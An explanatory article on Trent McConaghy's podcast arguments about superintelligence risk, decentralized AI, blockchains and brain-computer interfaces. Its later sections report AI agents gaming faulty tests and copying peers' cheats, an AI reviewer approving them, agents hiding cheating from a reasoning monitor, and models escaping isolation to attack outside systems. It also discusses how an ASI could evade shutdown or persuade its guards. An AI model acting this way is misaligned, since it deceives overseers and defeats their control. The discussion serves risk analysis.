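# Trent McConaghy on The Jim Rutt Show: superintelligence risk, brain-computer interfaces and decentralized AI

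## The speakers and the 2019 conversation about blockchains, DAOs and AI

Trent McConaghy is an AI engineer and entrepreneur who has spent his career on software for designing computer chips and, since 2013, on blockchains. He has appeared three times on *The Jim Rutt Show*, the podcast of the businessman Jim Rutt. Over those conversations he argued that AI far beyond human ability may be only years away, that the usual proposals for keeping it safe will fail, and that people should connect their brains to computers to keep up, a programme he calls bci/acc. The first conversation, in September 2019, was about blockchains and data, and came before nearly all of these arguments. But it included the idea of AI software that owns property and has no owner itself, which McConaghy later brought into the debate on superintelligence.

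### The two men and their interests

McConaghy began AI research in 1997 at Canada's defence department, according to CoinDesk's *Trent McConaghy*, a speaker biography from 2025. Two years later he co-founded Analog Design Automation, which made AI tools for circuit design. Synopsys, a chip-software company, bought it. His second company, Solido Design Automation, used AI to deal with variation in chip manufacture, and Siemens bought it. In 2013 he turned to recording digital art on Bitcoin, and in 2017 to Ocean Protocol, a project for trading data over a blockchain.

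According to the podcast Clearer Thinking's biography of him, Rutt has been chairman of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, and chief executive of the internet company Network Solutions. He also invested in Analog Design Automation and chaired it, so he and McConaghy had known each other since about 2001. The interview is friendly, though Rutt questions McConaghy hard about the engineering.

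Both men had a financial interest in the subject. Ocean has its own token, a tradeable unit on a blockchain, whose price depends partly on whether people believe in the decentralized AI that McConaghy recommends. McConaghy was also an official adviser to SingularityNET, his friend Ben Goertzel's decentralized AI network, and Goertzel advised Ocean in return. In October 2024, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 260*, Rutt disclosed that he had long held both projects' tokens. He had bought them at or near their first public sale and had bought none in the past year. He therefore probably already held them in 2019, when he and McConaghy discussed the Ocean token's price and he did not mention any holdings.

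The 2019 conversation is episode 13 of The Jim Rutt Show. McConaghy returned in February 2024 for episode 222, to present bci/acc. His third appearance, with Goertzel, was *EP 260 Ben Goertzel and Trent McConaghy on a Crypto Merger* (2024), dated 1 October. They discussed merging their tokens with a third project's and forecast when human-level AI would arrive. McConaghy doesn't seem to have appeared a fourth time. The eight newest episodes in the show's archive in June 2026, numbers 339 to 346, all have other guests. The transcripts are rough, and neither Rutt nor his guests revised them.

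### The terms

McConaghy defined the AI terms in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the whole range of mental tasks a person can do, whereas older "narrow" AI does one, such as laying out a circuit. Goertzel instead emphasizes whether a system can take leaps beyond its programming and knowledge about as well as people can. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than people in most or all domains. McConaghy talks of ten, a hundred or a thousand times smarter, but there is no agreed unit for measuring this, and Goertzel concedes that neither AGI nor ASI has a sharp definition. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain into a computer, and some designs also write signals back.

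A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep, so that no single party controls it. Its basic purpose is to prevent double spending, which requires the computers to agree on which payment counts if someone sends the same coin to two people. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold and transfer assets by its own rules. It runs on every machine in the network, so no single company can switch it off the way Amazon can switch off code on its own servers. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is an organization whose rules and funds are held in smart contracts instead of by managers. It can pool money as a company does, and its members may be people, programs or other DAOs.

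### Blockchains as incentive machines

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 13*, McConaghy starts his argument with how Bitcoin pays strangers to maintain its network. Computers all over the world, known as miners, race to guess a number that passes a mathematical test. About every ten minutes one of them wins, and in 2019 the winner received 12.5 new bitcoins. A miner's chance of winning equals its share of all the guesses, so people who want more coins buy more machines. The guessing protects the record of payments, because anyone who wanted to rewrite past payments would have to out-guess the rest of the network.

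Miners want coins, but together they raise the network's total guessing rate. McConaghy, who had built optimizers for circuits, recognised this as another optimizer. Its goal, which engineers call an objective function, is in the code, and the payments draw people into serving it. With a different goal, the code could pay for something other than guesses, so a blockchain becomes a general machine for producing incentives. He said governments already produce incentives through institutions, pointing to *Why Nations Fail* by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. A blockchain might supply some of the same common goods without an office of ten thousand people. He saw it as a help to governments, not a rival.

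Changing the goal is hard because few other goals are as easy to measure. Software can count guesses perfectly, since anyone can check a winning number instantly. Ocean was to pay people for supplying "relevant" data, but no program can measure relevance directly, so the payments would depend on downloads and the number of tokens a supplier had staked. Suppliers can download their own files, however, so paying for downloads will produce them whether or not the data is useful.

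Rutt liked the idea of a record that requires no trusted party but thought it was too expensive, and he thought many blockchain enthusiasts treated the matter almost as a religion. He estimated that Bitcoin cost about 5% of its total market value a year to run, compared with less than 1% for the American banking system, which he also considered inefficient.

That was somewhat high. Miners received 12.5 coins every ten minutes, or about 657,000 a year, which was 3.7% of the roughly 18 million coins then in existence. They also earned fees. Because miners compete, what they spend tends towards what they earn. The code halves the reward about every four years, and after the halvings of 2020 and 2024 the same calculation gives about 0.8%. As a share of value, most of the cost that bothered Rutt has gone, and the payment for security has shrunk with it because they are the same money.

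McConaghy agreed that Bitcoin was grossly inefficient and had hopes for newer designs. Under proof of stake, participants lock up tokens instead of burning electricity, and lose them if they break the rules. He expected such networks to succeed within two or three years. This was a good prediction, since Ethereum, the largest network for smart contracts, switched to proof of stake in September 2022.

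Rutt had also been hearing promises about speed for years. McConaghy had described the obstacle as the "DCS triangle", in which existing systems could manage only two of three properties at once: being decentralized, consistent (no double spending) and scalable. Bitcoin handled at most about ten transactions a second. In one common family of voting protocols, traffic grows with the square of the number of participants, so increasing them from 100 to 10,000 multiplies traffic by 10,000. One way to avoid this is to draw 100 participants at random from the 10,000 and replace them every day, before they have time to form a cartel. McConaghy considered the triangle an engineering trade-off, not a law of nature, but when asked, he said nobody could be sure of a solution.

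### DAOs as life forms, and AI that owns things

A smart contract can hold a balance that only its own code can move. If nobody can change that code, McConaghy calls the contract a DAO, and he counts Bitcoin as one. When David Krakauer, who runs the Santa Fe Institute, asked why DAOs should interest a scientist, McConaghy answered that a DAO is "a life form", an idea he credits to the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Bitcoin is hard to kill because thousands of copies of its record exist and people keep providing machines to run it. McConaghy said attacks strengthen it because each one leads somebody to fix a flaw.

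But those somebodies are human programmers. McConaghy believed Bitcoin's last major bug dated from 2013, but its developers had patched one in September 2018 that would have let a miner create coins from nothing. His other example undermines the comparison more. In 2016 an investment fund on Ethereum called The DAO collected about $150 million. An attacker used a flaw in its contract to drain a large part of the money, and within weeks most of Ethereum's users agreed to rewrite the record and return the money. Although nobody could alter the contract, the people running Ethereum's computers could still reverse its effects.

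He also saw DAOs as a possible successor to the corporation that would need no legal structure. American courts have nevertheless applied existing law to DAOs. A federal judge in California refused to dismiss a suit against Lido DAO and a group of its institutional investors over an alleged sale of unregistered tokens, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Courts have treated DAOs as unincorporated associations where they can identify the people in control, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures*.

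The case CryptoSlate reported on involves McConaghy himself. Ocean combined its token with those of SingularityNET and Fetch.ai in 2024 and left the alliance in October 2025, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*. In November 2025 Fetch and three token holders filed a class action in New York against Ocean's foundation, its OceanDAO and its founders, including McConaghy. They allege that Ocean presented OceanDAO as fully autonomous, with some 700 million tokens set aside for the community, and then converted most of these tokens and sold the proceeds. Ocean's foundation contests the claims. In February 2026 the founders asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it has no jurisdiction over defendants in Romania and Germany or over the decentralized organization, according to Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v.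 Pon et al*. The dispute is over who controlled Ocean. McConaghy said openly in 2019 that any three of five people could upgrade most of its code, and that the plan was to give up that power gradually.

He was excited by the idea of AI software running in this way. An AI DAO would act as its own agent, trade with people and other programs, and accumulate resources. Elsewhere he described a version of this as a thought experiment called the "ArtDAO", which Podbay's notes to another interview summarise as a piece of autonomous AI code that becomes independently wealthy. He spent only a few sentences on the idea with Rutt. Later in the same conversation, while discussing another subject, he said that running a neural network of any real size directly on a blockchain is not feasible, which is a serious obstacle to an AI DAO. The wallet can be on the blockchain, but the model has to run on ordinary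 servers that somebody owns. The same difficulty applies to his 2024 claim that nobody could switch off a decentralized AI.

### Ocean and the car-makers

Ocean itself had a more practical purpose. In the mid-2000s, McConaghy said, researchers noticed that ten or a thousand times more data would reduce a model's errors more than years of work on the algorithm. Facebook and Google had both the data and the experts. Most large companies had data but could do little with it, while many AI specialists had no data to train models on. The gains therefore went to a few firms whose business was advertising. He thought it was dangerous for a democratic election to depend on Facebook improving its algorithms.

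McConaghy wanted Ocean to be a public utility for data. Owners could set up marketplaces and decide who could use their data, buyers could run calculations on private data without copying it, and the network would issue tokens to people who supplied useful open data. He treated data as the scarce resource. In both 2024 episodes he talked a good deal about chips and money instead, and open data does not help a newcomer who lacks those.

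His main example came from Toyota's research institute. It had calculated that safe self-driving cars would need 500 million miles of driving data, which Toyota would take a couple of decades to collect alone. Sharing would be quicker, but no car-maker wants to give its data to a rival. Ocean built a prototype, and the idea then passed to MOBI, an industry consortium whose members, according to McConaghy, make 80% of the world's cars.

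The method is federated learning. A neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights, which start out random. Each firm uses its own machines and recordings to calculate how to adjust every weight to reduce the model's errors. Firm k's correction is Δₖ = −η∇Lₖ(w), where w is the current list of weights, Lₖ measures the errors on that firm's data, ∇ takes the slope and η sets the step size. The firm sends back only Δₖ. The shared model adds the average correction to w, and the process repeats. BMW gets a model trained partly on Toyota's recordings without seeing the recordings itself.

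Rutt objected that computation has to sit close to the data. Toyota might have ten terabytes of raw recordings, and nobody can train on those over a network. McConaghy rightly replied that the heavy calculation runs in Toyota's own data centre, beside the recordings, and that adding the corrections together takes little computation.

Rutt then asked how Toyota could compute a correction without having the network there. McConaghy insisted that the model never travels to the car-makers. Rutt was right to question this, because the formula contains w, the current weights, and a firm cannot compute the slope without them. In ordinary federated learning, every participant receives a copy of the model in every round. McConaghy had warned that a clever engineer can extract private information from a finished model, and his remedy was to lock the model inside a DAO and limit the questions anyone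 may ask it. That limit does not restrict a participant who already has a copy. The raw recordings do stay with the car-makers, and McConaghy thought BMW could keep a model trained on driving data if it raised no privacy problem, but a model trained on medical records would raise one.

The objection Rutt knew best from his career was that two firms may label the same measurements using categories that do not match, so no shared model can learn from both. McConaghy expected sellers to adopt common formats because no one buys incompatible data. He looked to MOBI's working groups for a standard, but they had not agreed on one by the time of the interview.

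Almost nothing in the episode concerns danger from AI itself. The Jim Rutt Show's notes for the episode, *EP13 Trent McConaghy*, break down its 68 minutes by topic. Three minutes go to AI on Ocean and SingularityNET, and no topic is AI safety. The two men discussed engineering ethics, leaks of personal data and the power of Facebook and Google, but neither asked what a program that is hard to shut down and free to accumulate wealth might do to the people around it.

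## February 2024: the risk from superintelligence and the case for merging with computers

McConaghy returned to Rutt's podcast in February 2024 more worried about software that nobody can switch off. His case for bci/acc started from a forecast that ASI was perhaps three to ten years away. In the transcript, he bases this forecast on what he hears and reads and on the surging demand for AI chips, but gives no calculation. Rutt called the forecast arguable and suspected that ASI was more than ten years off, though he knew some very smart people who believed AGI was imminent.

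### How much room there is above human intelligence

Rutt had once talked with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, and the economist Robin Hanson about how far machines could surpass people. The gap might be small, because a person with enough time, pencil and paper can solve a great many problems. But Rutt's reading in psychology and neuroscience had persuaded him that people are a weak form of general intelligence. Their working memory holds four to six items, they alter a memory each time they recall it, and their neurons fire at most once a millisecond and on average about once a second.

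McConaghy saw no ceiling. He measured the gap in computing power, taking one human brain to equal 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion arithmetic operations a second, a figure he got from the engineer George Hotz. This unit is imprecise. Rutt credited the brain with 100 trillion synapses, each firing about once a second, or 10¹⁴ events a second. At 20 petaflops, that allows 200 operations for each event. If one operation were enough, every computer would be worth 200 times as many people. McConaghy spoke at different points of machines worth a hundred people and ten million people. A machine with a thousand times the computing power of a brain is also not necessarily a thousand times smarter.

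Rutt thought brains still had one large advantage, in that all their synapses can work at the same time. McConaghy replied that graphics chips also work in parallel and that companies were buying them as fast as Nvidia could make them. He described this demand as AI itself wanting more computing power, borrowing the writer Kevin Kelly's phrase about what technology wants. But Meta's managers made the decision to buy 350,000 of Nvidia's best chips. Their order is evidence about investment, not about what an ASI would want, which is what the danger depends on.

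### The ant analogy

McConaghy said that people are at least a thousand times smarter than ants, and that if ants asked us to make ourselves as dumb as they are, we would ignore them. An ASI would be at least a thousand times smarter than people, which would put us in the ants' position. He allowed that the chance of it respecting human rights might be 10% or 90%, but said nobody can guarantee it. His argument only requires a reasonable chance that an ASI won't respect them.

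This is enough to make the risk worth taking seriously, and anyone who is sure that an ASI would be kind has to show why. The investor Ralston (2026) makes the same point in *Stop!* by comparing people with chimpanzees. People dominate the planet because they outthink other species, and they don't intend to give up that position to chimpanzees.

The analogy does not explain why an ASI would be indifferent to people. Unlike ants, which had no part in making us, people build AI systems and choose what to reward in training. Whether that training can produce lasting concern for people is the central question in AI safety, and we cannot answer it by comparing people to ants. McConaghy's example is also odd, because we could refuse to become as dumb as ants and still leave them alone.

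Ants are also a special case because we cannot talk to them. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 of food a day. She argues that people would gladly pay that but have no way to offer the deal. An AI could offer people deals, including simply that they move out of the way to avoid being killed. Grace concedes that people may eventually have less to offer an AI than talking ants would have to offer us.

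Thompson (2025) reaches a similar result with a simple economic model of an ASI that wants to acquire as much as it can. If people can flee to a rival ASI, competition limits how much each one takes. A single ASI with no rivals has a stake in everything people will produce, so it taxes them instead of destroying them. Even an ASI with no long-term stake may pay for what it wants, because people can withhold future work. All three results require human work to be worth something to the ASI. If the ASI is a thousand times more capable than people and can build its own workers, human work may no longer have that value, and the ant analogy would fit better.

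Rutt added that people may still be able to direct an ASI for a short time, during which one great power could order it to conquer another. If the ASI later acquired a will of its own, it might go on to conquer everyone else. The first step is easier to believe than the second because it depends only on human motives.

### Slowing down, or letting go

McConaghy's main objection to slowing AI down was that everyone would have to do it. A single country or company that kept going could dominate the rest, and he did not expect either the United States or China to take that risk. He also feared that governments would use safety as an excuse for surveillance and control. Rutt recalled the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause, and said nothing had happened. He called this a multipolar trap, in which each party does something harmful to all because any party that abstains will lose.

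McConaghy thought the bigger problem was that a delay doesn't remove the danger. Rutt defended Yudkowsky, saying he would agree that there is no solution yet and ask for another ten years to work out the mathematics. Rutt didn't think the world would grant them, but he didn't find the request absurd. Rutt had the stronger argument, because McConaghy's own plan needs time more than most. McConaghy described it as a horse race that people were losing, and by the end of the episode he was hoping for anything that might gain a few years.

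His political prediction has held up so far, since no pause had come into force by December 2026. But there is much more political support for one than in 2024. In September 2026 American lawmakers proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). In the same week 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and the UN secretary-general called for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*), but calls for a halt were still growing in late November (Common Dreams, 2026, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). McConaghy's comparison with nuclear weapons is also less discouraging than he supposed, because although countries kept their weapons, the world's stock of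 warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000.

Some people would accept being replaced by ASI. McConaghy attributes to Google co-founder Larry Page the view that ASI is the next stage of evolution. McConaghy had worked on evolutionary algorithms for years and thought this could well happen, but he objected because he is human and wants humanity to have a role in the future. Rutt felt the same. That preference needs no further defence, but McConaghy's version is surprisingly modest. He would be content if, a century from now, some of the intelligences running on computers had human minds in their ancestry. By a loose standard, today's language models already qualify, because companies train them on human writing. If he wants more than this, he needs a particular person to survive in the machine.

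### Many AIs that check one another

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology, including AI, developed faster and spread widely. Its answer to the danger is to let everyone have powerful AI, so that millions or billions of systems keep one another in check. McConaghy compared this to the three branches of the American government and to the thousands of computers that maintain a blockchain. On the show he called the approach healthy and realistic and presented bci/acc as part of it. But *bci/acc*, the slides for his talk on the subject, lists "speed it up" among the inadequate answers because it "doesn't mitigate AI overtaking".

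These two judgements are compatible. Spreading AI widely may stop one company or government from controlling everybody else, but a stable balance among ASIs would protect them from one another without helping people, just as the balance of power among human nations doesn't help ants.

The balance may not be stable. In a 2024 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, doubted that competing AIs would stay close in capability, because one that found a way to improve itself could use it to find further improvements before its rivals did. He proposed a variant of e/acc called d/acc (the "d" stands for "defensive" or "decentralized"), in which developers favour technologies that protect people over those that help attackers. Jaupi reports in *Vitalik Calls for "Soft Pause" on AI Development to Mitigate Risks* that Buterin has also proposed a temporary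 limit on industrial-scale AI computing. In April 2026 he debated Guillaume Verdon, a founder of e/acc, in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* about whether anyone can or should steer AI progress.

Rutt supported the idea of wide access by pointing to open language models, which anyone can download and run. He said they were rapidly catching up with the big companies' commercial models, and that in two or three years it would be very hard to withdraw them. He was right that nobody could recall them, but they have not caught up. In December 2026 the best open models are Chinese and some months behind the best commercial models available to the public, and the leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. If a few months' lead is enough to start the runaway improvement that Buterin described, open models will not prevent it.

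Systems that check one another also have to judge independently, and Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that AI agents often don't. He gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code failed. Agents could pass it only by writing code to fool it, which their instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those who could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. When he added an AI reviewer, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats also cheated.

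In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, cheating reached 30% when the honest agents kept quiet and 12% when they warned their neighbours that the test was faulty. So agents can restrain one another to some extent, but they don't all judge independently, especially when they are copies of one model, as they were in these networks. Bitcoin's computers have a simpler task, since each can check a payment by a fixed rule without relying on the others' judgment. Vaid's agents were writing code, not competing for power, so his results are evidence about whether AIs will supervise each other, but offer little evidence about whether they would fight.

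### Cages, wrappers and better training

McConaghy argued that people couldn't simply unplug a misbehaving ASI, because anything so intelligent would already have spread itself over many computers, as Bitcoin has. He thought more elaborate confinement would also fail, because the ASI could persuade its guards to release it. He pointed to Kevin Mitnick, a famous hacker who got into computer systems by telephoning people and talking them into giving him access. Rutt agreed, saying that all his real successes as a young hacker had come from deceiving people, once by impersonating a colonel.

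The point about guards is stronger. The other applies only if the AI has already escaped, and copying a large model is harder than copying Bitcoin's records. An escaped model would still need somebody's servers, as McConaghy's remarks in 2019 implied, and their owner could turn them off. But isolation has proved unreliable even with today's models, since, according to Ralston, several leading laboratories have reported models that got past it and attacked outside systems.

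In his slides, McConaghy also uses a picture of a clown to dismiss the idea of asking an AGI to solve the problem. The obvious argument behind the joke is that people would have to trust the AGI before they knew how to make one trustworthy. This is a good reason not to hand over the whole problem, but researchers could still use weaker systems for parts of the work they can check. He also rejects alignment added after training, which he calls a wrapper, because of "endless jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

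McConaghy treats alignment during training differently. He asks whether we can align something a thousand times smarter than us, and answers that we should start with something equal to us, which his own proposal does. Vaid's results give some support to alignment during training, though a programming test is very different from controlling an ASI. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain why it behaved better than the other models.

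### Why connect brains to silicon

McConaghy's own answer is to give people a "competitive substrate", a substrate being the material a mind runs on. ASI will run on silicon, which keeps getting faster, while brains stay as they are. He describes a "silicon Midas touch", in which whatever silicon touches begins to improve exponentially, and concludes that brains should touch it too.

That conclusion needs more than contact. When engineers speed up one part of a system, the slow parts limit the gain, a rule known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of a task has to pass through the brain and a computer does the rest N times faster, the whole task gets faster by

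1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

If the brain does a tenth of the work and a computer a thousand times faster does the rest, the task speeds up 9.9 times. Even an infinitely fast computer would raise that only to ten. The whole person can improve exponentially only if the brain's share of the work keeps shrinking.

There are two ways to make the connection, uploading and BCIs. Uploading would copy a mind into a computer, but McConaghy considers it an unsolved scientific problem and too distant to help within ten years. Rutt also saw no prospect of it in ten years and doubted it would arrive by the early 2040s. McConaghy thinks BCIs, however, have become mostly a matter of engineering. That view has some merit for medical devices but is premature for the enhancement of healthy people. Nautilus' *We’ve Got News for You About Supercharging Your Brain* describes the path from helping stroke patients to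 giving people superpowers as "neither direct nor inevitable".

Bandwidth, the amount of information that passes between brain and computer each second, matters to McConaghy for two reasons, the first of which is speed. He thinks much faster than he can talk, so having to put his thoughts into words would slow down both him and the computer. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* disagrees, arguing that an AI that wants to help will understand speech very well, so the bottleneck is more likely to be how fast people think. Rutt's description of the brain supports this objection, because a mind that can hold five items at once will not hold more just because they arrive faster.

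The other reason is control, since a powerful computer may develop aims of its own if its connection to the brain carries little information. McConaghy wants the brain to correct the computer constantly, and compares this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method companies use to train chatbots. People compare a model's answers, a second program learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the company trains the model to give answers that program rates highly. In McConaghy's version, each owner's brain would provide the feedback directly.

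Buterin shares part of this concern. In February 2026, responding to a developer who had built an AI agent to earn money and copy itself, he warned against lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs, ForkLog reported. McConaghy's design would make that distance about as short as possible. But more feedback helps only if the owner can tell good behaviour from bad. In earlier research that Vaid describes, developers trained agents with a monitor that read their reasoning and penalised signs of cheating. Under strong pressure, the agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it. Similarly, if the owner's brain rewards whatever feels right, the co-processor could learn to produce that feeling whether or not it is behaving well.

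### From a tenth of a brain to a thousand brains

The co-processor is the computer linked to a person's brain that is meant to become part of that person. McConaghy would start it at about a tenth of the brain's power and let it grow only as fast as bandwidth allows, because a computer that was too powerful at the beginning would seem like somebody else. It would then rise to half the brain's power, to parity, and eventually to a thousand times. By his measure of 20 petaflops to a brain, the steps look like this:

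| Co-processor's power relative to the brain | Petaflops | Brain's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 91% |
| 1 | 20 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 17% |
| 10 | 200 | 9% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.1% |

McConaghy expected feedback to keep the co-processor aligned until it matched the brain's power, and perhaps until it had two or five times as much. He was much less sure beyond that. He thought an intelligence might emerge in the silicon that felt either like part of its owner or like a child, open to guidance but acting on its own. He hoped its history would keep it aligned, but gave no mechanism for this. A mechanism matters most once the brain can no longer follow what the co-processor does. Starting small gives people a chance to catch early mistakes, but a co-processor that behaves well at five times the brain's power might still behave badly at a thousand times.

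McConaghy imagines this process ending with a 90-year-old on their deathbed. The body is failing, but the co-processor works perfectly and does almost all the thinking, so the person disconnects the dying brain, "like a fingernail", and lives on in silicon. He said no big scientific obstacle stood in the way. That is a strong claim, since nobody has shown that a co-processor could take over a person's memories and character while the brain is still working, or run a whole mental life without it.

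Even if engineers manage all of that, no increase in bandwidth will settle whether the person has survived. McConaghy argues from the way tools become part of us. A cyclist soon feels the bicycle as an extension of the body, and he quotes the phrase "natural-born cyborgs", which he credits to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, though it is the title of a 2003 book by the philosopher Andy Clark. But even if a bicycle feels like part of its rider, it does not continue to be the rider after the rider dies.

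Philosophers who think a person is a living organism would say that the patient dies when the brain does. Others think a person survives wherever enough memory, character and intention continues in the right way, so for them survival depends on what the silicon contains. *Research direction*, a speculative proposal for gradual uploading, at least addresses this by proposing to train an artificial network to predict the brain's own activity and write activity back. A co-processor trained only to please its owner might be an excellent assistant with none of the owner's memories. Asking the silicon side would not help, because McConaghy expects it to insist that it is the same person whether or not that is true.

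The case is harder still if the patient recovers. If someone in good health disconnects the co-processor at 60, the living person and the program would both claim to be the same individual, and in the ordinary sense they cannot both be right. McConaghy acknowledged that his plan raises many philosophical questions, but he did not discuss them with Rutt. These questions matter to his argument because, if the program is only a descendant of the person, the result is close to the replacement by machines that he rejected when he discussed Page.

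In his slides, the final stage is also "on-chain" so that nobody else can control it, and both human and artificial minds become "Sovereign General Intelligences". They would then be impossible to unplug for the same reason an ASI would be, so people still living in biological bodies would have to rely on these former humans having kept their values.

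## February 2024: how people would get there, and Rutt's objections

McConaghy's plan needs millions of people, and preferably billions, to have a fast connection between brain and computer. In February 2024 almost nobody had one. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had announced its first human implant only days before the recording. McConaghy saw three hurdles: engineers had to build a fast enough device, regulators had to approve it, and the public had to want it.

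### Two routes to a mass market

Neuralink is taking the hurdles in that order. It built an implant, got permission to test it on people with serious medical conditions, and would have to win over healthy people last. In his slides, McConaghy favours starting with healthy people. A start-up would sell a headset that needs no surgery, so regulators would have little to object to. The company would look for a use attractive enough to sell the headset to millions. Those customers would soon want a faster connection, especially once they saw what patients with implants could do. Their demand would eventually make it acceptable for healthy people to have implants or optogenetics, which alters neurons genetically so that they respond to light.

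McConaghy also complains in the slides that regulators give 95% of their attention to whether a device is safe for one ailment and 5% to the risk that AI poses to everyone. He expects western governments to relent because of that risk, or "hungry smaller nations" to go first. The percentages are illustrative. An agency that approves medical devices has no mandate to weigh the danger from superintelligence.

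His own experience shows how hard the first step is. In the 1990s he tried a finger sensor that was supposed to let players steer a skier by thought, and he hit about 70% of the poles. He bought new devices over the years, but the signal was always too poor to build a company on.

The first use he had in mind for a better one was silent messaging, which he calls "sming". The wearer thinks a text message, and a friend reads it as subtitles on a pair of glasses. The input could come from electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, from eye-tracking, or from throat sensors that detect silently mouthed words. Rutt imagined his private opinion of a colleague going out to everyone in a business meeting. The wearer could also silently ask a language model what the capital of Portugal is, or whether somebody is lying.

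The most ambitious use is conversation in pictures. The wearer imagines a scene, the device reads a rough version of it from the visual cortex, an image model fills in the detail, and a friend answers with another picture. This idea excited Rutt, who thought people exchanging images every 25 milliseconds might develop a new kind of language.

McConaghy said that Stephen Hawking had typed all his books by EEG, as evidence that typing by thought was decades old. This is wrong, because Hawking used his muscles. He chose words on a screen with a hand switch and, when his hand grew too weak, with a sensor on his glasses that detected movements of his cheek. His case does show how useful a slow interface is to somebody who has no other.

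Rutt objected that healthy people do have other options. He had bought Google Glass, never found a use for it, and given it to someone who wanted it for a museum. He could not see himself wearing a large device on his face to send slow text messages when he could take out his phone. He thought a new product had to be about five times better than the old one. McConaghy agreed, admitted that he did not know which use would catch on, and hoped that 50 or 100 companies would each try something different.

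That is sensible if the hard part is finding the right use, but if the hard part is the signal, a hundred companies reading the same weak signal may all fail. Sabi, one company taking this route, is developing a beanie that it says turns thoughts into text, according to StationLM's *The $10M+ Bet on a Beanie That Reads Your Brain* (2026).

People type about 36 words a minute on a smartphone and speak about 160 in conversation, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. To pass Rutt's test, a device would have to reach about 180 words a minute, which is five times faster than a phone and also faster than talking.

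### What implants can do

The most thorough evidence on implants comes from *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026), which followed one 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people. Surgeons had placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls his speech muscles. When he tries to talk, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting, and a language model turns the sounds into the most likely words from a 125,000-word vocabulary.

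He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, with no researchers present, and kept a full-time job. The decoder got 53% of his 183,060 sentences exactly right. He corrected another 13% and rated 26% as mostly correct, which leaves about 8% wrong. His carers needed about 20 minutes a day to connect the equipment, because wires run through his skin.

In October 2026, Neuralink released its first speech results, from one participant's first week. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) that the company had not published a full paper or said what kind of test it used. Neuralink plans to recruit about six people for the study, whose main purpose is to measure safety.

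A third system reads attempted finger movements, with each letter of a keyboard corresponding to a finger and a direction. Mass General Brigham's *Brain Computer Interface Enables Rapid Communication for Two People with Paralysis* describes how two paralysed people learned to type with it.

| Implant and task | People | Words a minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech aloud, set sentences (Card and colleagues) | 1 | 31 | under 1% |
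| Silent speech, set sentences (Card and colleagues) | 1 | 50 | 3.5% |
| Everyday use at home (Card and colleagues) | 1 | 56 | rated by sentence |
| Neuralink speech, first week (IT之家) | 1 | 75 | 5.8% |
| Finger typing, faster user's best (Mass General Brigham) | 2 | 22 | 1.6% |

Speech implants have become much more accurate but hardly any faster. In 2023 one team reached 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of about a thousand words, and another reached 62 words a minute with a vocabulary of 125,000. The second team's decoder got 23.8% of words wrong, according to *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026).

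The speed may level off because these devices read the commands that the brain sends to the speech muscles, so users can go no faster than they can attempt to speak. To be faster than ordinary speech, a device would have to read language before the user tries to speak. Paradromics (2026), an implant company, reports that its first participant shows distinct patterns of brain activity when she only imagines speaking. Its chief executive expects users to query and control AI models this way before long, which is close to what McConaghy described.

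The fastest implant is currently about twice as fast as typing on a phone and half as fast as talking. A healthy person who had brain surgery to get one would still communicate faster by talking. But someone who spells out words with their eyes may manage only a few words a minute, and for them the same implant easily passes Rutt's test. Neuralink's decision to start with patients therefore makes commercial as well as medical sense.

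McConaghy needs far more than this, because in his plan bandwidth limits how powerful the co-processor can safely become. In his slides, he expects bandwidth to grow a hundredfold or more. The longest comparable record is for moving a cursor. In 2017 the best of three patients in a Stanford study reached 3.7 bits a second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. By January 2026 one Neuralink user had passed 10 bits a second, slightly more than most people achieve with a mouse, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). The rate grew 2.7 times in about nine years, and at that pace another hundredfold increase would take about forty years.

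Two records are a weak basis for a forecast, and better hardware could speed up progress. Paradromics' *Think Fast* puts the capacity of the company's device at over 200 bits a second. No person has communicated at that rate, though, and higher capacity does not give the user more to say.

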